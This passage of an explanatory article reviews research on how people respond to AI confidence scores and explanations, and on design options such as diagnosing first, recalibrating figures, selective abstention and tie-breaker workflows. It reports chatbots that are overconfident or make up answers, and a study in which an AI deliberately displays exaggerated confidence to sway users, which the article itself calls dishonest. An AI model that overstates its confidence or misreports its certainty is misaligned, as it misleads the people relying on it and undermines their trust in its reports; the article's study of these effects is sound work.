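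One researcher watched recordings of the discussions and noted why teams revised their answers. Teams followed agreement between AI systems in 54.8% of cases and their own knowledge in 35.0%. They cited an explanation in 4.4% of cases and a confidence score in 2.2%. In the statistical analysis, confidence also did not strongly predict whether teams revised their answers.

The teams were right to ignore the AI's confidence scores, because when people and AI disagreed, using those scores to decide between them worked about as well as tossing a coin. In one case, one AI teammate agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer because its explanation drew on the text of the question, and that answer was correct.

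Explanations with specific clues from the question seemed to help. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw one. But players tended to choose explanations with quotations and familiar-looking wording, whereas the best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question. The experts had disregarded an unreliable number but relied partly on unreliable features of the prose.

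Teams were still swayed when an AI agreed with them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. An AI that repeats a person's mistake is probably persuasive even without confident wording.

Gor and colleagues only observed the teams, so confident systems may have written better explanations or faced easier questions. A stated confidence of 95% may also sway a player who doesn't mention it. Unlike most chatbot users, the players knew the subject, saw two systems side by side and could watch them succeed or fail for hours. Their rate of picking the right answer when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, though changes in the questions' themes between rounds may account for some of the rise.

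This is compatible with the results on length. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of the research, distinguishes explanations that are merely fluent from those that let people see where the model's reasoning differs from their own. It cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which the second kind made people better at judging when to delegate. An expert can compare the model's reasoning with her own, but a person who has never seen the film has nothing to compare with the detail about the Fiat.

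Koch also suggests that people who read a fluent explanation may mistake it for their own understanding. This would resemble the drift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found with percentages. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing it when they asked participants at the end how accurate they expected to be on similar questions. But participants in the second round each saw both long and short explanations, so their answers can't show whether the long ones made them surer of their own knowledge.

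### How reliable the signals are now

Users would have less to discount if models expressed confidence accurately. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case of inaccuracy from a 2025 study, in which Google's Gemini played Pictionary. Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right, got fewer than one right, and then estimated that it had gotten 14.4 right. The university's researchers still suggest asking chatbots how confident they are. This gives users a number instead of only a tone, but the Gemini case shows that the number may be no more accurate.

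Models have improved greatly since then, but they differ in how readily they guess. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Meta nearly halved how often its Muse Spark 1.1 model makes up answers, because the model now more often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor, but it makes up answers more often and is more confident in its wrong answers.

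How much a user can conclude from a model's choice to answer depends on how readily the model guesses. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first gives wrong answers to 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest, so about 29% of its answers are wrong. The second gives only 2 wrong answers and declines 38, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. A user who has learned to trust the second model's plain statements would trust the first model's far too much, even if the two wrote in the same style. The difference would matter less if the first model hedged its guesses.

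The radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0 tests stated confidence directly. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, gave 200 cases to 16 models, which had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or say "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a right diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

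Accuracy alone explains little of that gap. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed 51% of cases on the first version of the benchmark, compared with 83% for radiologists. On the second version, the same model was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but at least one other model had a higher main score. Several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Models with freely downloadable weights and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. CRASH Lab's researchers say several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

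Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test, which may do better. The overall scores are also the wrong measure for a radiologist who wants to correct a chatbot's confidence, because they combine how often a model is right with its stated confidence.

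## Changing the display or the workflow instead of the user

Instead of relying on radiologists to discount a program's stated confidence of 90%, a hospital can show them the figure only after they have read the scan, change the figure, withhold the program's advice in some cases, or stop using the program as an adviser. The correction is then the designer's job, and for most of these options the designer needs information that the radiologist also lacked, such as how often the program is right when it reports 90%.

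### Reading the scan first

The simplest change is to have users make their own judgment before they see the AI's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then revealed the output and could revise their diagnosis. The AI gave a percentage for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above.

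| Measure | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| AI's flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The overall percentages show little of the effect because most findings are absent from any one dog. Someone who marked everything as absent would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time and been right 93% of the time. Among the flagged findings, which are more informative, the order of work made a difference of 6 percentage points.

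Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start also seem to have responded more to the flags than to the percentages. They marked 20% of the findings that the AI put at 55% to 59%, and 48% of those at 60% to 65%. In the other group the increase was from 25% to 40%, and most of that must reflect differences in the findings themselves, since those radiologists rarely changed anything after seeing the flags. Designers may therefore need to pay more attention to the flag than to the percentage next to it.

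Agreeing with the AI more often barely improved accuracy, because only 52% of its flags were correct. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were right slightly more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The experiment's 19 participants were too few to measure these differences well.

Diagnosing first protected the radiologists from bad advice mainly by making them ignore advice in general. The eight who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and they changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly proposes requiring accountants to record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful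 reliance or entrench a wrong first answer, though the veterinary results suggest that entrenchment is a real risk.

People may give up a numerical estimate more easily than a diagnosis. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, experts' assisted estimates were on average about halfway between their unaided estimates and the AI's. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether or not this made them more accurate, and moved further under time pressure.

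A first reading also doesn't remove the influence of the confidence figures a radiologist saw on earlier scans. In the income-prediction experiment, participants always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, and their confidence still drifted towards its 80%. If seeing the program's confidence on 29 scans has made a radiologist surer of herself, her first reading of the thirtieth will be too confident before the program shows her anything. Fogliato and colleagues found that the order of work made no difference to how likely radiologists thought their marked findings were. But both groups saw the AI's figures throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed a drift that affected both.

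### Correcting the figure

A designer can instead recalibrate the program by checking how often its past answers were right at each level of confidence and displaying that frequency. If answers given with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, the program displays 70%.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, recalibrated two neural networks, one that forecast rain in Australia and one that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. This cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. The researchers then showed rain forecasts to 150 people, who rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and loan predictions to another 175, who rated how likely they would be to approve the loan. Each person saw 20 cases and learned what happened in each. The ratings of people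 shown the recalibrated figures followed those figures about as closely as other people's ratings followed the original ones.

This is weaker evidence against recalibration than it seems, because the outcome was a correlation between ratings and figures. Suppose a program lowers all its rain forecasts by 10 points, and people become less willing to cancel by a matching amount. Their decisions may improve a lot, but the correlation stays the same.

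Recalibrating an AI's stated confidence can mislead experienced users. Li and Steyvers point out that designers can tolerate more miscalibration if people learn to correct the AI's confidence themselves. But those users have to unlearn the correction when the figures become accurate. Suppose a radiologist has learned to read 90% as 70% by shrinking the log odds. If an update makes the program display an accurate 70%, she will read it as 58% until she notices the change.

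### Correcting for how people read probabilities

Even an accurate figure may mislead if people misread probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the weight *w* that a person gives to a probability *p* is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

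When γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value, and lower values mean more distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At that value, people treat a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%. The researchers therefore applied an approximate inverse of the formula, since the exact inverse has no simple form, so that a calibrated 79% would be displayed as about 90%.

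In both tasks, people's decisions followed the displayed figures significantly more closely with recalibration and this correction than with recalibration alone. Their reported trust in the program did not change noticeably.

It isn't clear that the correction helped anyone decide better, because Nizri and colleagues measured agreement with the program, not the quality of the decisions. The correction also pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and more widely spread figures tend to produce higher correlations whatever people think of them. The researchers tried to rule this out with a group that saw similar figures but random outcomes, and the correlation was lower in that group. But people in that group could see that the forecasts were worthless, which would lower the correlation by itself.

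### Adjusting the figure to the user's own confidence

A designer can also calibrate the figure separately for each level of the user's own confidence. Suppose a program's answers stated with 80% confidence are right 90% of the time when the radiologist leans toward the same answer, and 60% of the time when she leans toward a different one. If she entered her view first, the program could display 90% or 60% instead of 80%.

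*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people and a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and reported their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, which was calibrated by design, and could change their guess.

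The researchers controlled which 21 cards people saw. In one group, the sample tended to show too few red cards when the pile held more than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it held fewer. This hid the information people needed to correct the AI. It also produced pairs of cases in which both the person and the AI were surer of red in the case where red was less likely. The largest such reversal was 20 percentage points, compared with 6 points in a group that saw unbiased samples.

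The researchers then used data from another 302 participants to adjust the AI's figures to people's own confidence. They gave the adjusted figures to a new group that faced the same misleading samples. The largest reversal fell to 12 points. But people made the best available guess only about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, and the evidence for this improvement was strong only when the first guess had been good.

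When their first guess was bad, groups with naturally well-aligned figures were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than the group with misleading samples. However, they had also seen different cards, so a designer could not get this gain by changing the display. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer adjustments or more data.

Because the adjusted figure already takes the user's opinion into account, she should adopt it outright. If she combines it with her own reading as if the two were independent, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study tended to do, she counts her own opinion twice. If months of use make her more confident, the program's record of what her confidence means will go out of date.

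### Overstating the AI's confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a designer can exaggerate the confidence displayed with it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked members of the public to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same slider, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated.

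People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict when people would respond to advice and another to predict how far they would move. They then searched for the display that would lead to the best final answers, using this rule for the answer the AI favoured:

log odds shown = β + α × log odds of the AI's actual confidence

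This is the same straight line Li and Steyvers use to describe how a person reads a figure, but the designer applies it before the person sees the figure. If users halve the log odds, for example, a designer can double them first. A true 70% then appears as 84%, and users read it as 70%.

The researchers gave 50 Americans per task either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) gives the example of raising 70% to 80%, and reports that exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. With new participants in Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

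These gains depended on the advice being more accurate than the people who received it. Unaided participants were right 64% to 73% of the time, and the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more was likely to help. The benefit was largest on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. If a program were less accurate than its users, the same exaggeration would do harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or whether people would adapt over time. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for fact-checkers suggest that people would adapt and the benefit would then disappear.

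The more basic objection is that the display is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and they say their methods are not suitable for practical use. They describe the exaggeration as a possible nudge to help people understand what a probability means. James Zou, one of the researchers, adds that accurate but vague advice can't prevent mistakes if people ignore it.

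That defence works best if every user misreads figures in the same way, because the false figure then gives each of them a true belief. But users differ, and a display that helps one radiologist would mislead a colleague who reads probabilities correctly. She might also copy the 84% into a report, where another doctor would take it as the chance of cancer. The hospital can't easily solve this by telling people about the exaggeration, because they would then discount the figures. The correction for distorted probabilities has a milder form of the same problem, because it also displays figures that are false if taken literally.

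### Giving advice only some of the time

A program can also withhold its advice when that advice is unlikely to help. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. They answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer.

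Some participants received AI advice on every decision. Others read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be beneficial, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice that differed from their first answer.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
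|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, though the drop among less confident participants was not significant on its own. The effect of abstention varied with how skilled people thought they were, but their actual accuracy on first answers did not predict it.

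Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was similar in both conditions before the first abstention. Afterwards, it fell to 41% with the AI that always advised and was 67% with the AI that sometimes abstained. The self-rated experts also found the AI that sometimes abstained less tiring to deal with. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to this, but they estimate that it added only about 2 percentage points, so most of the 15-point increase needs another explanation.

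One possibility is that the comparison AI annoyed confident users by recommending an alternative where the selective AI stayed silent, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that people who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they checked this in only a small group.

The experiment is encouraging about getting experts to use good advice, but it offers little evidence on how to protect them from bad advice. The AI's recommendations were always sound, so accepting more of them could only help or make no difference. Participants did not have to be finance professionals, and the AI abstained at random, whereas a real system would abstain when it was unsure.

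A real system that abstained when unsure would still express confidence by answering, as a chatbot does when it doesn't decline a question. A radiologist would still need to know how often the program is right when it gives an answer.

### Taking away the adviser role

The options so far still require a person to weigh the AI's answer against her own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method that doesn't, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them by judging the case afresh. Nobody has to discount the AI's confidence, because nobody sees it. The final answer is always one that at least one person chose.

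If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree gives the right answer 86% of the time and uses the second person in 35% of cases.

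Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. To simulate the tree, the researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

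The tree did better because people with an AI adviser usually stuck to their first answer. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time. In the same situation, the tree's second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time.

The same feature makes the tree worse when the AI is wrong. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had a right answer kept it 80% of the time, but the second person backed it only 47% of the time, probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The tree was about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital whose AI failed more often, or failed mainly on dangerous cancers, might reach a different conclusion.

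The tree also uses more labour, since it needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews. Some of the gain may come from having another person's judgement, which the adviser arrangement lacks. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role. In their simulations, the tree was much more accurate when the second person was a high performer, but when it was a low performer, people did slightly worse than with ordinary AI advice. On the hotel reviews, the tree also did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations. People alone were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, so they made poor tie-breakers.

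These simulations use data that other researchers collected, so they don't show how people would behave in a working tree. A second reader who knows that she sees only disputed cases may read them differently. A first reader who hears every week how often the program agreed with her could become surer of herself, as may have happened in the income-prediction experiment.

### What each option needs

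| Option | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | Users who complete a real reading before they look | They also ignore good advice, and their self-confidence can still drift |
| Recalibrated figure | Known error rates at each level of confidence, and stable cases | Experienced users may go on correcting it |
| Figure adjusted to the user | The same, plus a record of the user's own confidence | Small benefit so far |
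| Figure corrected for distorted probabilities | An estimate of how these users misread probabilities | The figure is literally false, and better decisions are unproven |
| Overstated confidence | An AI more accurate than its users, who must not learn of the exaggeration | It misleads people |
| Selective advice | A reliable way to tell when advice will help | It may put off users who feel less expert |
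| Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | A competent second reader for perhaps a fifth to a half of cases | More mistakes when the AI is wrong |

Error rates are hard to measure accurately. Doctors order biopsies mainly for the spots that look worst, so a program recalibrated on biopsy results alone could display figures that are too high for other spots. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software update can also change the error rates and make a corrected figure wrong again, and users who have learned to trust the correction will have little reason to check it.

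Having users make their own judgement before they see the program's advice requires no error rates and took no extra time in the veterinary study, so it is the easiest option to adopt. The tie-breaker requires only a rough idea of the program's accuracy, but the hospital has to pay for the second reader. If it can't, it could let the program decide alone when the program is confident, as in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking policy, but the hospital would then need figures it can trust.
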